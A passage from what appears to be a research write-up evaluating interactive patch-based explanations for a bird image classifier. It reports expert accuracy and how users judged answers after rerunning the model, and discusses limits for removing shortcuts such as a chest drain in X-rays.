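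Over 1,400 decisions, accuracy was 73.6% with the interactive version and 72.7% with a fixed explanation, a difference that was not significant. The experts rejected wrong answers about 60% of the time with both versions, although those using the interactive one reran the model almost twice per photograph on average.

| What happened after the user changed the patches | Correct decisions about the original answer |
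|---|---|
| Right answer stayed the same | 90.8% |
| Right answer became wrong | 75.2% |
| Wrong answer stayed the same | 52.6% |
| Wrong answer became another wrong one | 62.1% |
| Wrong answer became right | 65.4% |

Users seem to have taken a stable answer as a sign that it was correct, but a model can give the same wrong answer from many different patches. The patches that users excluded also still had some influence, because the classifier chose its 50 candidate photographs using the whole image.

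The researchers note that the birds were well centred and clearly visible, so the classifier's original choice of patches was usually good enough. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about removing a suspected shortcut. In the iFAM experiments, removing a part that captured indoor furnishings improved accuracy, but the researchers chose the part themselves. Koh and colleagues likewise used recorded labels to simulate correcting concepts.

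A chest drain would be a harder test of the same kind of interface. If the clinician removes the drain from the image, the diagnosis may not change, because the collapsed lung is enough on its own to produce it. The clinician would therefore also have to keep the drain and remove the signs of collapse, which requires a realistic image edit as well as a button for rerunning the model.
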